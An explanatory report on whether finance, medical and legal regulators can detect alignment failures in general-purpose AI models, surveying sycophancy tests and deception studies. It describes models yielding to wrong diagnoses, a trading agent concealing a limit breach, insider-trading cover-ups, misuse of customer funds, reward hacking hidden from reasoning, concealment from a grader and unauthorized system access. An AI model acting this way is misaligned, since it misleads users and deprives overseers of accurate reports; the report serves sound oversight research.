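# Can Domain Regulators Detect Alignment Failures in General-Purpose AI Models?

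## What are domain regulators being asked to detect?

A domain regulator is a public or professional body that oversees one sector. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees drugs and medical devices, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and each state licenses doctors through a board and lawyers through a court or bar authority. Banks, clinics and law firms now do part of their work with the same few AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can tell people what they want to hear, misreport their own actions, or behave differently after an update. Regulators in finance, medicine and law designed their methods to detect other problems, and it is unclear how much of this behavior they can detect.

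### What regulators look at

Domain regulators license people and firms, approve products, examine the businesses they supervise, take complaints and punish violations. The mix differs by sector. The FDA does much of its work before a product goes on sale. Bank examiners return to the same bank over the years to read its files and question its staff. A bar authority admits a lawyer once and then mostly waits for complaints.

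According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA usually evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use, and a manufacturer that wants to change it generally has to file again. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices under this system, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. None appears to have used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images.

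Bank supervisors examine the quantitative models that banks use as well as the banks themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit score is a typical example. The bank can check the score against ground truth, an independent record of the right answer or the actual outcome, which in this case is whether borrowers repaid. The three agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance because it is too new and changing too fast, although the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still apply the same general risk management to it as to anything else they use.

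For a bar authority or a medical board, the object is a person, who has duties and can lose a license.

### One model in a bank, a clinic and a law firm

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained for many tasks and built into many products; the FDA calls it a foundation model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why such models are difficult for regulators. An older AI system has one job, and its builders train it on examples with known answers. An evaluator therefore knows what to measure and which inputs to expect, and can expect a second evaluator to get the same result. A language model starts by learning to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Nobody has specified a job, so there is no obvious score to compute. The same model can also behave quite differently after someone adapts it with extra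 training or new instructions.

The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product or service or uses it in professional work, and the user types the question. For example, one developer might sell three customers access to the same model over the internet. A bank uses it to answer its customers' questions and draft letters refusing credit. A software company turns it into an assistant for clinics, where doctors ask it about doses. A law firm gives it to junior lawyers for research.

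A bank's supervisor can examine its files, controls and contracts, and can also rely on laws about outcomes. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give specific reasons for turning someone down, whether a person or a machine made the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks finance as the sector with the most developed instruments because its rules govern decisions regardless of the technology used. That seems right for refusal letters, but such rules help less when an assistant warmly agrees in a chat that a customer can afford a second mortgage, because the bank has not refused anyone credit.

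Two regulators have some power in the clinic. The medical board regulates the doctor. The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, roughly software intended for diagnosis or treatment, and the company that makes it. A product does not become a device merely because it includes AI, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). If the assistant only handles the clinic's paperwork, it is probably outside the FDA's authority.

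Neither body oversees the model's developer as such. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that companies typically do not create foundation models for an individual product or intend them as devices, and that a different company usually builds the medical application. That company is responsible for the finished product but may know little about the model's design or training data. The FDA kept this division in an August 2026 discussion paper, under which the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model alone, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

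The law firm is the simplest of the three cases, because a court or bar authority has power over the lawyer who signs the filing. That lawyer is responsible for the software used to prepare it.

So each regulator oversees the deployer, while much of the behavior in question comes from the developer. The European Union's AI Act instead treats model providers, system providers and deployers as a chain and regulates each separately (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). In July 2026, Sheldon Mills of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority suggested that the country review whether general-purpose models themselves need regulating, since they now shape people's decisions about money (Stanciuc, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, 2026). But many countries rely heavily on sector rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*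 (2026) counts 101 legal and policy instruments that apply to general-purpose AI, of which 25 govern a single sector. Financial services account for 21 of the provisions in those instruments and health for 8.

Wang and colleagues make a decent argument for leaving oversight to sector regulators. They argue that a model that writes children's stories and legal briefs has no single risk profile, so a rule aimed at the model has to leave out the details that make any particular use dangerous. A bank examiner knows those details for banking. But the argument holds only if the examiner can tell when the model is at fault.

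### What counts as an alignment failure

An alignment failure is behavior that departs from what the developer, deployer or user legitimately intends, and that results from tendencies the model learned in training rather than from a lack of ability.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws closely related distinctions. Misuse occurs when a user directs the system to do harm against the developer's intent, misalignment when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system causes harm without knowing that it would. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely enough to include a bias that a model picked up in training and applies by something like instinct. Its standard is the developer's intent alone. A regulator needs the wider standard because it acts for patients and clients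 who have never dealt with the developer. The word "legitimately" keeps that standard from becoming too wide, so a model's refusal of a fraudster's request does not count as an alignment failure.

Misuse is easier to separate out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies misuse by the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked. A system that performs perfectly for a swindler is therefore being misused, but harm from a system's errors, bias or design while someone uses it for its evident purpose doesn't count as misuse. The rule is a good one, but it groups ordinary errors with alignment failures. Four invented cases show how much harder it is to tell those two apart.

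A doctor at the clinic asks the assistant for the highest safe daily dose of a drug for a small child. The drug's maker halved the limit last spring, after the model's training data ended, so the assistant gives the old figure no matter how anyone phrases the question. This failure is due to inability, and access to a current drug reference would fix it.

Now suppose the model does have the new limit and gives it correctly. The doctor replies that she has always prescribed twice that much, and the assistant answers that, on reflection, her figure is fine. The child gets the same wrong dose, but this time the cause is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Asking again without the doctor's opinion can tell the two cases apart. Even then, the diagnosis is open to some argument, because a doctor's opinion is some evidence,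 and a model with a weak basis for its first answer has some reason to change it. It has much less reason when the first answer came from the current label.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adopts Du and colleagues' division of sycophancy into agreement with false claims, with the user's judgments, and with the user's feelings. An assistant that confirms a wrong drug dose agrees with a false claim. A bank's assistant agrees with a judgment when it tells a customer that borrowing against the house to buy shares sounds exciting. A law firm's assistant agrees with a feeling when it echoes a divorce client's fury. The dose can be checked against a drug label, but no comparable reference exists for the judgment or the feeling.

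The most commonly suspected cause of sycophancy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they liked. People tend to like answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) credits this explanation to Perez and colleagues (2022) and argues that researchers have never clearly distinguished sycophancy from ordinary personalization. A regulator would face the same problem, because a bank can legitimately want a pleasant assistant.

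The third case takes place on the bank's trading desk, where the model works as an agent, meaning that it takes actions through other software as well as writing text. It exceeds its buying limit to get a good price, then writes an end-of-day summary that omits the trade, although its working notes record both the trade and the limit. This is deception, which means causing a false belief by contradicting or concealing the information the model is acting on. The evidence to look for is the conflict between the notes and the summary, which can be found without settling whether software has intentions. The same misleading summary would not be deception if a fault in the reporting software had cut off the last line, and it would be misuse if a trader had told the agent to leave the trade out.

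Last, a junior lawyer asks for a precedent and the model supplies a case that doesn't exist, with a name, a court and a year. This is normally an error. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists hallucination, the confident fabrication of plausible information, separately from deception, in which a model misrepresents its own actions, knowledge or intent. If the model also claims to have checked the citation in a legal database when it ran no search, that claim is deceptive, even though the citation itself is only an error.

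The definition of alignment failure is also hardest to apply to the fabricated case. Not having the precedent is a lack of ability, but answering anyway with complete assurance looks more like a habit produced by training, and one could fairly call that bluff an alignment failure. Calling it an error by default at least reserves the charge of deception for cases where someone has evidence of what information the model was using.

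An update shift is a change in behavior caused by a new model version, system prompt or setting. (A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer or deployer places before every conversation.) A well-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT more flattering. Hall Render lists the parts of a medical product that can change after release: the underlying model, the prompts, document retrieval, the safety filters, the code that connects these parts and the user interface. Some of these belong to the developer and some to the deployer. Many shifts are harmless or welcome, and a shift is an alignment failure only if the new behavior departs from what people legitimately intend. But after any shift, the results of tests on the old version may no longer apply.

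Drift is the broader term and covers any decline in measured performance over time, whatever the cause. For example, a clinic's AI assistant may perform worse after the clinic starts treating more children, even if no one has changed the software.

### Noticing, finding the pattern, tracing the cause

To detect an alignment failure, someone must notice a bad output, establish that it is part of a pattern, and trace the pattern to the model and version that produced it. These steps need different evidence, and a regulator can do well at one but have no means of doing another.

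Suppose the child in the earlier example, whose doctor talked the assistant into the wrong dose, ends up in hospital. A pharmacist there compares the chart with the drug label and complains to the state medical board. The doctor, anxious to explain herself, hands over a screenshot of her exchange with the assistant. The board has now noticed the wrong output and has a label to prove it wrong.

The pattern is harder to detect because the clinic kept its medical notes but not its conversations with the assistant. The board doesn't license the software company, which has no duty to help but agrees to search its records. It finds forty exchanges in which a doctor disputed a dose, and the assistant gave way in nine of them. This suggests a pattern, but some of the nine doctors may have been right, so the board would have to check each case against the drug label and the patient.

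The board's expert then tries to trace the cause. Three months after the event, the expert types in the same question and the same objection, and the assistant keeps to the correct limit. Since the event, the developer has replaced the model with a newer version under the same name, and the software company has rewritten its system prompt, which previously instructed the assistant to be supportive of clinicians. The model's answers also vary somewhat from run to run. To determine which of these explains the different answer, the expert would have to run the old version with the old prompt many times. But the developer has withdrawn the old version, no record links the screenshot to a version number, and the board has no authority over the developer. The board reasonably reprimands the doctor for not checking the label and closes the file. It cannot tell other clinics that were using the same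 version whether they had the same problem.

Better record-keeping would fix only part of this. Wang and colleagues argue that once a second company has adapted a model or built it into a larger product, nobody can cleanly separate the two companies' contributions to see who caused which behavior. The board also lacks information that only the developer has and that patient charts would not show. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former officials of the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau list open questions, including what a company knew about sycophancy before it released its latest update, which tests it ran, and who approved the release.

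A regulator may not need to trace a failure to its source if the deployer can be held responsible. The lender must give its reasons whatever software it used, and in product liability a court can hold everyone in the chain of sale responsible and let them sort out who pays. A deployer that must answer for the harm will put pressure on the developer, but this works only if the deployer can see the behavior and switch to a version without it. The clinic could do neither, because it had kept no conversations and had no control over which version it used.

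## Can outside tests reveal sycophancy in professional advice?

A regulator can test a model for sycophancy without the developer's help, but a single answer will rarely show it. Suppose a bank customer writes that she has decided to move her savings into shares, and the assistant replies, truthfully, that shares have usually beaten cash over long periods. This looks sycophantic only when the examiner sees that the same assistant told another customer, who wants to stay in cash, that cash is wise because shares can fall by half. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) distinguishes hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, from sycophancy, which biases responses toward what the user already believes. An examiner who checks a sycophantic reply sentence by sentence may therefore find nothing wrong.

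A tester can detect sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion, keeping all the facts the same, and counting how often the answer moves toward that opinion.

### Counting the flips

The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change after the user states an opinion or objects. Suppose a tester asks a clinic's assistant 200 dosing questions, and it gets 160 right and 40 wrong. The tester then poses as a doctor and disagrees with every answer, proposing a wrong dose where the assistant was right and the correct dose where it was wrong. When asked for a final answer to each question, the assistant changes 64 of the 200, a flip rate of 32%.

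Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because language models choose their words partly at random. So the tester replays the conversations without the doctor's objection, asks again for a final answer, and finds that 12 answers change.

| | With the objection | Objection deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned (of 160) | 40 (25%) | 8 (5%) | 20 points |
| Wrong answers corrected (of 40) | 24 (60%) | 4 (10%) | 50 points |
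| All answers changed (of 200) | 64 (32%) | 12 (6%) | 26 points |

The 20-point gap in the top row is the sign of sycophancy. The 50-point gap below it is mostly desirable, since the clinic wants an assistant that accepts corrections. But an assistant that agreed with everybody would also correct every wrong answer, so the two rows have to be read together. A much worse assistant could have the same 32% flip rate if it abandoned 60 right answers and corrected only 4 wrong ones. Chance alone would almost never produce a 20-point gap on 160 questions, but it could easily produce a gap of two or three points, which is why careful testers repeat each conversation several times.

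The control run matters because models can change their answers even when the question stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, changed their multiple-choice answers about as often when researchers repeated a question exactly as when they reordered the options. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds another safeguard by asking each question with no opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, and by keeping separate rates for harmful and helpful changes.

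Sycophancy test results can depend heavily on how the user words an objection. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, comparing each with a control that left out the user's line. On 240 short moral dilemmas, some users asserted the opposite verdict and others only questioned the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion and by 5 when the user mildly disputed the answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22. Claude Opus 5 did not move under either kind of pressure. Averages also hid large differences between dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by about 26 points overall, but by 92 on the ten dilemmas where its own answers had been close to evenly split. A bank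 that chose its supplier by a single published sycophancy score could therefore choose badly.

Small differences in prompt layout can also mislead testers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) advises them to check whether only one version of a prompt names a candidate answer, and whether the versions put an instruction in different turns of the conversation.

Testing for sycophancy doesn't require knowing why a model's answer changes, though training on human ratings is the main suspected cause. Developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. If raters favor agreement even slightly, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, even on questions that no rater saw. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy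 in five commercial assistants across four tasks and concluded that it probably reflects how developers train such models.

### Medicine has the best evidence

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether five models would comply with illogical requests about 50 pairs of brand and generic drug names. For example, acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so nobody can truthfully explain why one is safer than the other. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied every time, and Llama 3 8B complied in 94% of cases. Llama 3 70B refused most often, in 21 of the 50 cases. Earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, which rules out ignorance as the main explanation for their compliance.

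The problem was easy to reduce. When the prompt told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. Extra training on 300 examples also worked, although the retrained GPT-4o mini then complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests and the retrained Llama 3 8B with only 12. The paper presents this as an acceptable balance, but a busy clinic might disagree. All five models are now old, and the experiment tested whether models go along with a false premise, not whether they abandon a correct answer.

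Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, directly tested whether newer models retreat from their diagnoses under pressure. They rewrote 1,391 exam questions and case reports in the patient's voice and gave them to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which then powered the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Each model ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then pressed a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The team ran every conversation five times.

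On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a close alternative to the correct one. For close alternatives, the rates were lower for Sonnet 5 (10.7%) and Luna (15.7%). When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Sonnet 5 never accepted the claim, Luna accepted it 2.8% of the time, and Google's older Gemma 3 27B accepted it 50% of the time. The models agreed most often, in 43% of conversations, with a patient who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing.

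Counting only switches to the diagnosis the patient named would miss much of the harm. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the close-alternative conversations, more often to a third disease than to the one the patient named. Across the nine models, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations where the patient voiced doubt without naming a disease. In the control, where the patient asked only a neutral follow-up question, Luna still dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain, so some of its switching is instability.

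AI models may give in more readily to a doctor's objection than to a patient's. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, the kind a hospital can run on its own computers, on 500 medical questions. Its 1.2 million trials varied the user's claimed job, the evidence offered, the timing of the false claim and the model's access to the verified answer. The models gave in 2.53% of the time when the false claim came with the question and 6.99% when it came as a challenge to a correct answer. Under such challenges, they gave in 9.01% of the time to self-described physicians and 5.05% of the time to laypeople. Placing the verified answer in the system prompt lowered the rate at which they gave in only from 7.80% to 6.30%, so giving a model a drug reference may do little to reduce sycophancy, even if it fills gaps in the model's knowledge.

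The gap between roughly 7% and 23% probably has as much to do with the questions as with the models. Ping and colleagues found that sycophancy varied more from question to question than from model to model, so the choice of questions strongly affects the result. One of their five models, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded all the answers. It had the lowest sycophancy rate under challenge, 0.41%, although its grades agreed closely with those of human raters.

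These are simulated conversations, and the two larger studies used questions with settled answers. *MedPRESS* (2026) is closer to practice because it tracks unsafe agreement over five turns of pressure from a patient and records the turn when the model gives in.

### Finance gives mixed results

In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) found that AI models warned enthusiastic investors about fraud at least as strongly as neutral ones, contrary to the study's preregistered prediction that enthusiasm would weaken the warnings. Seven models gave investment advice in 3,360 conversations covering twelve legitimate, risky or fraudulent schemes. On a five-point scale, their fraud warnings averaged 4.64 for enthusiastic investors and 4.57 for neutral ones. Further pressure led a model to endorse a fraud in only 9 of 3,350 observations. But GPT-4o mini's warnings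 weakened by 2.33 points after one round of pushback, while Claude's and Gemini's grew slightly stronger. The study also had 1,201 people play the adviser. Before any pressure, they endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds, while the models endorsed none. These people were not licensed advisers, and many of the frauds were fairly obvious.

Models look more sycophantic when the user's view reaches them as background information than when the user proposes an answer. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about company accounts. GPT-5.2 answered 87% correctly, whether or not a user proposed a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the prompt included a user profile with stated preferences that contradicted the right answer. With a neutral profile it was 83%, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. The finding deserves some caution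 because the researchers work for Writer, which sells AI to businesses, and do not state how many questions they used. The paper's two main tables are also inconsistent about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A test can check for sycophancy even when nobody expresses a view. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should cut from its research or marketing budget. Every version gave the same facts about the investment, but two sentences in the system prompt changed whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. A separate document showed that the chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. In half the trials the company was about to clear the target, and in the other half it was about to miss narrowly, so a budget cut could secure the bonus.

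Across 5,757 trials, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points when the bonus was at risk. Those reporting to the auditor raised it by 4.3 points, perhaps because an expected shortfall is a reason to save money no matter who reads the recommendation. The 3.8-point difference is the estimate of loyalty to the boss, but the statistical evidence for it is weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test). Two other checks support it. There was no such shift for equipment purchases, which would not affect the bonus, and the effect was larger when the bonus went to the model's supervisor than when it went to another executive. Five of the eight models reacted clearly. Some memos mentioned the bonus, including 41% of those sent to the auditor when it was at risk. Others left it out. In one example, the model calculated in its working notes that the cut would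 secure the bonus, but its memo to the chief executive gave only ordinary business reasons.

An AI model's advice can be biased without being sycophantic. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) compared a small 2023 model's replies to posts on an investors' forum with replies written by people. The model was more optimistic about the shares than people were, even when the post was pessimistic. If it had merely been agreeing with the posts, it would have been more pessimistic in those cases. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) likewise found that AI advice raised the risk of investors' portfolios on five measures, but that kind of bias could affect every customer, whatever their opinions. Testers can distinguish sycophancy from general bias by presenting a model with opposite opinions.

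None of these finance experiments tested a bank's own assistant with the instructions its customers actually encounter, or advice about mortgages, insurance or debt.

### Law has the least direct evidence

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) is the most elaborate legal test. Twenty-five legal experts wrote two accounts of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one of what the client believed and one of what the court found. A simulated client gave the model the first account, the model asked questions and wrote a legal memo, and the experimenters scored the memo against the second account. The best of 26 models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 on legal reasoning. In a dispute about performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the relevant facts but followed the client's preferred theory and resolved none of the legal issues.

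That may be sycophancy, or the model may not have known how to analyze the claim. The benchmark has no version in which the same client describes the same facts without a theory, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Its other results don't settle the question either. Combative clients did less damage to the models' work than deferential or reticent ones did.

*Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* applies pressure more directly, in 6,305 interactions. One legal model ranked second-safest when users claimed professional authority, yet kept its answers on fewer than 7% of items when faced with a series of objections. It had already abandoned most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement, before anyone claimed a credential.

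Other legal experiments test related weaknesses. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) added misleading material that looked authoritative, and accuracy on a European Union law test fell from 35.7% to 14.8%. That material came from a document rather than the user's opinion. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 false premises in questions on Islamic law. GPT-5 and Grok 4 accepted 18% to 25% of them and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%, but a model can accept a false premise because it doesn't know the law, not because it is sycophantic. The legal evidence lacks a simple paired test on current models that compares answers to the same question with and without a lawyer's mistaken view.

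### When agreeing is right

A test that penalizes every change of mind would reward stubbornness, which is no better for a client than flattery. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, found that models doing investment analysis often kept their first judgment despite contrary evidence.

Whether a model should yield to a user who disagrees depends on who is more likely to be right. Suppose that when doctors dispute an assistant's dose, the assistant is right in 60% of cases, the doctor in 30% and neither in the rest. The assistant should then keep its answer and ask for the doctor's reason. If the doctor cites a newer drug label, the doctor is more likely to be right, and the assistant should change its answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) test this by separately measuring how often a model abandons a right answer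 under pressure without evidence and how often it corrects a wrong one when given real evidence.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less willing to accept valid corrections. In the same study, this training cut Llama 3.1 8B's unjustified reversals by 33 points on a fact-checking test, but cut its justified corrections by about 50. All four models in the study were small, and some combinations of training did better, so the trade-off may not be inevitable. It is still a good reason for regulators not to use a maximum flip rate as their only standard.

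Tact is easier to handle in principle. An assistant can gently tell a frightened patient that the lump needs a biopsy, and a tester should score whether it recommends the biopsy, not how gently it does so. Testing is harder when the comfort itself does harm. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* warns that a soothing reply that goes through the remote possibilities can reinforce the fear that treatment is meant to reduce.

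Clients also have preferences that an adviser ought to follow. One of the sample user profiles in Zhao and colleagues' experiment describes a finance team that uses its own simplified formula to calculate how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The test counts the result as wrong, but an analyst on that team might be annoyed to get any other figure. It is fair to expect the assistant to say which formula it used. The study also measured whether models acknowledge such influences, and in one set of trials, GPT-5.2 and two Claude models did so at most 2% of the time.

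Lawyers argue for one side as part of their job. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models told to write as a defense attorney produced case summaries that leaned slightly toward the defendant, as one would hope. A client can properly reject a settlement, and an assistant can help draft the refusal. The assistant becomes sycophantic when it raises its estimate of the chance of winning because the client is optimistic.

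### Who knows the right answer

In medicine, a tester can take correct answers from drug labels, licensing-exam questions and confirmed diagnoses, and have physicians check the cases. An emergency physician reviewed about a quarter of the cases in Manoranjan and colleagues' study and found that 2% of the wrong diagnoses were more plausible than intended. In finance, a tester can use company filings to check figures and repayment records to check answers about loans. No such record shows whether an investment suited a particular customer, because a gain or loss doesn't show whether the advice was sound. In law, court findings can supply the correct answer, but only for disputes that reached a judgment, and a later ruling or statute may change it.

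For matters of judgment, the closest thing to ground truth is the collective judgment of a panel of people. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of eleven models that used 2,000 prompts based on Reddit posts in which other users agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer more often than people did. A medical board or bar authority could convene a better-qualified panel for its own field, but it would have to pay for the panel and decide what to do when its members disagreed.

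A tester can get all of this material without the model's developer, but needs the deployer's system prompt and any user information the product feeds to the model, because two sentences about a boss, or one customer profile, can change the result. Testing the model without that context may miss a failure that the bank's customers encounter every day.

### What professional rules and proposals ask for

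Advice to professionals has begun to mention sycophancy by name. *Cross-Examining Your AI* (Bays, 2026) warns Oklahoma lawyers about it in the state bar's journal, as a practice tip rather than a rule. The FDA has proposed a test for over-reassurance, and state attorneys general have written to AI companies about sycophantic outputs. Former federal officials writing for Georgetown Law (2025) want independent audits that government agencies either conduct or can review. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers behind the Reddit comparison suggested testing models for sycophancy before release.

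A duty to check the assistant's output addresses a different problem, the professional's overreliance on it. Checking works well against a wrong dose or an invented case but poorly against a selective set of true statements, and the person checking is the one whose opinion the assistant has just repeated. Warnings may not help much either. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in which warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

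## Can outside tests reveal deception?

A tester can measure sycophancy from a model's answers alone. Deception is harder to establish, because the same false sentence can be a deception or an honest error, depending on what information the model had at the time. In a staged test, the tester knows what information the model had because the tester supplied it. In real use, an examiner needs records of what the model received and did, and those records usually belong to the deployer or the developer.

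### More than a false statement

Suppose the trading agent described earlier, which broke its buying limit, ends its daily summary with "All trades were within limits." A bank examiner can prove this false from the bank's trading records. To show deception, the examiner must also prove that, before writing the summary, the agent had both the limit and a trade confirmation showing the breach. If the confirmation arrived too late, or the bank's software had dropped the limit from an overlong prompt, the agent made an honest error.

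A model may overlook a fact it has been given, especially in a long document. The examiner can check for this by replaying the day's records to the agent, 50 times with the real limit and 50 times with a limit high enough to permit the trade. Suppose the summary mentions the trade in 46 of the 50 runs where it was permitted, but in only 9 of the 50 where it broke the rule. The agent can evidently find and report the trade, but it usually leaves it out when reporting it would reveal a violation. Carelessness alone would not explain that difference. The replay requires the same version of the model and all the input the agent received that day.

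### What each kind of record can prove

An examiner might have up to four kinds of evidence: the model's outputs, logs of its actions, its written reasoning, and measurements of its internal workings.

A model's outputs are the easiest evidence to get. Testers can use them to prove that a statement was false, if there is some ground truth to compare it with, or that the model gave two people different answers. Outside a staged test, outputs rarely show what information the model had.

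An action log records each command an agent sends to other software and each reply it receives. Investigators can prove some deceptions with little evidence besides the log. For example, a law firm that keeps the log can check without the developer's help whether its assistant ran a database search it claimed to have run.

Large collections of logs are difficult to search, even for the company that owns them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without authorization. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that the company found a fourth incident in August, after it began assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million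 transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the scan found no other incident as serious. A state medical board could hardly carry out a search on this scale.

Many models write out their reasoning, also called chain of thought, while working toward an answer. This text can reveal deception directly, as the trading agent's notes did. But reasoning that shows no deception is much weaker evidence that a model is honest, because the model can act on something it never writes down.

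Training can make such silence more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The researchers were looking for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned, which an examiner relying on the reasoning would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the pressure caused the silence.

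That was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models. But an examiner can't tell from a model's reasoning whether the developer trained it this way, and would have to ask the developer.

Internal measurements may reveal reasoning that a model leaves out of its written account. A model works by computing large arrays of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them that tend to accompany particular behaviors. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic documented a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about concealing its actions from the grader but left that reasoning out of its notes. Such measurements require access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. For a closed model,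 only the developer and people it authorizes have that access. A pattern that often accompanies concealment may also appear in honest work, so an examiner would need to know how often that happens before treating the pattern as evidence of deception.

### Staged misconduct in finance

In the best-known experiment on deception in finance, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play a stock trader. They told it that insider trading was unacceptable, then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip when it had enough incentive, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. Because the experimenters had written the tip themselves, they could tell from the outputs alone that the model's explanation did not match the information it had.

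Researchers at Italy's central bank extended this work to a different kind of misconduct, the misuse of customers' money. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa et al., 2024) bases its scenario on the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Twelve models each played the chief executive of a fictional trading firm that was allowed to use customers' money only to fill their orders. The firm was in trouble, and the head of its trading division asked to borrow customers' money to cover a loan. The model could refuse, approve part of the request or approve all of it, and the researchers counted any approval as misconduct.

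The researchers ran the basic scenario 500 times per model. OpenAI's o1-preview approved the request in 10% of runs, GPT-4 Turbo in 41% and GPT-4o mini in 47%. The other nine models approved it in at least 75% of runs, and GPT-4o did so practically every time. They then varied seven conditions, including the firm's governance, its regulation and the executive's attitude to risk. Each condition had three settings, and they ran each of the 2,187 combinations 25 times, for nearly 55,000 runs per model. Risk aversion, expected profits and regulation generally changed the models' choices in the direction economic theory predicts, but by very different amounts. A supervisor could therefore learn little from a single misconduct rate about how a model would act in another firm.

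*Chat Bankman-Fried* measures misconduct but not deception, because the test includes no report in which the chief executive might conceal the loan. Some of the misconduct may also be at least partly a failure of ability rather than alignment. According to Biancotti and colleagues, the models did not consistently recognize that using the money was unethical or illegal, and only o1-preview correctly applied the idea of a fiduciary duty, the obligation to put the customers' interests first. The experiment shows that staff at a financial authority can build a demanding test without a developer's help, although they wrote in a personal capacity.

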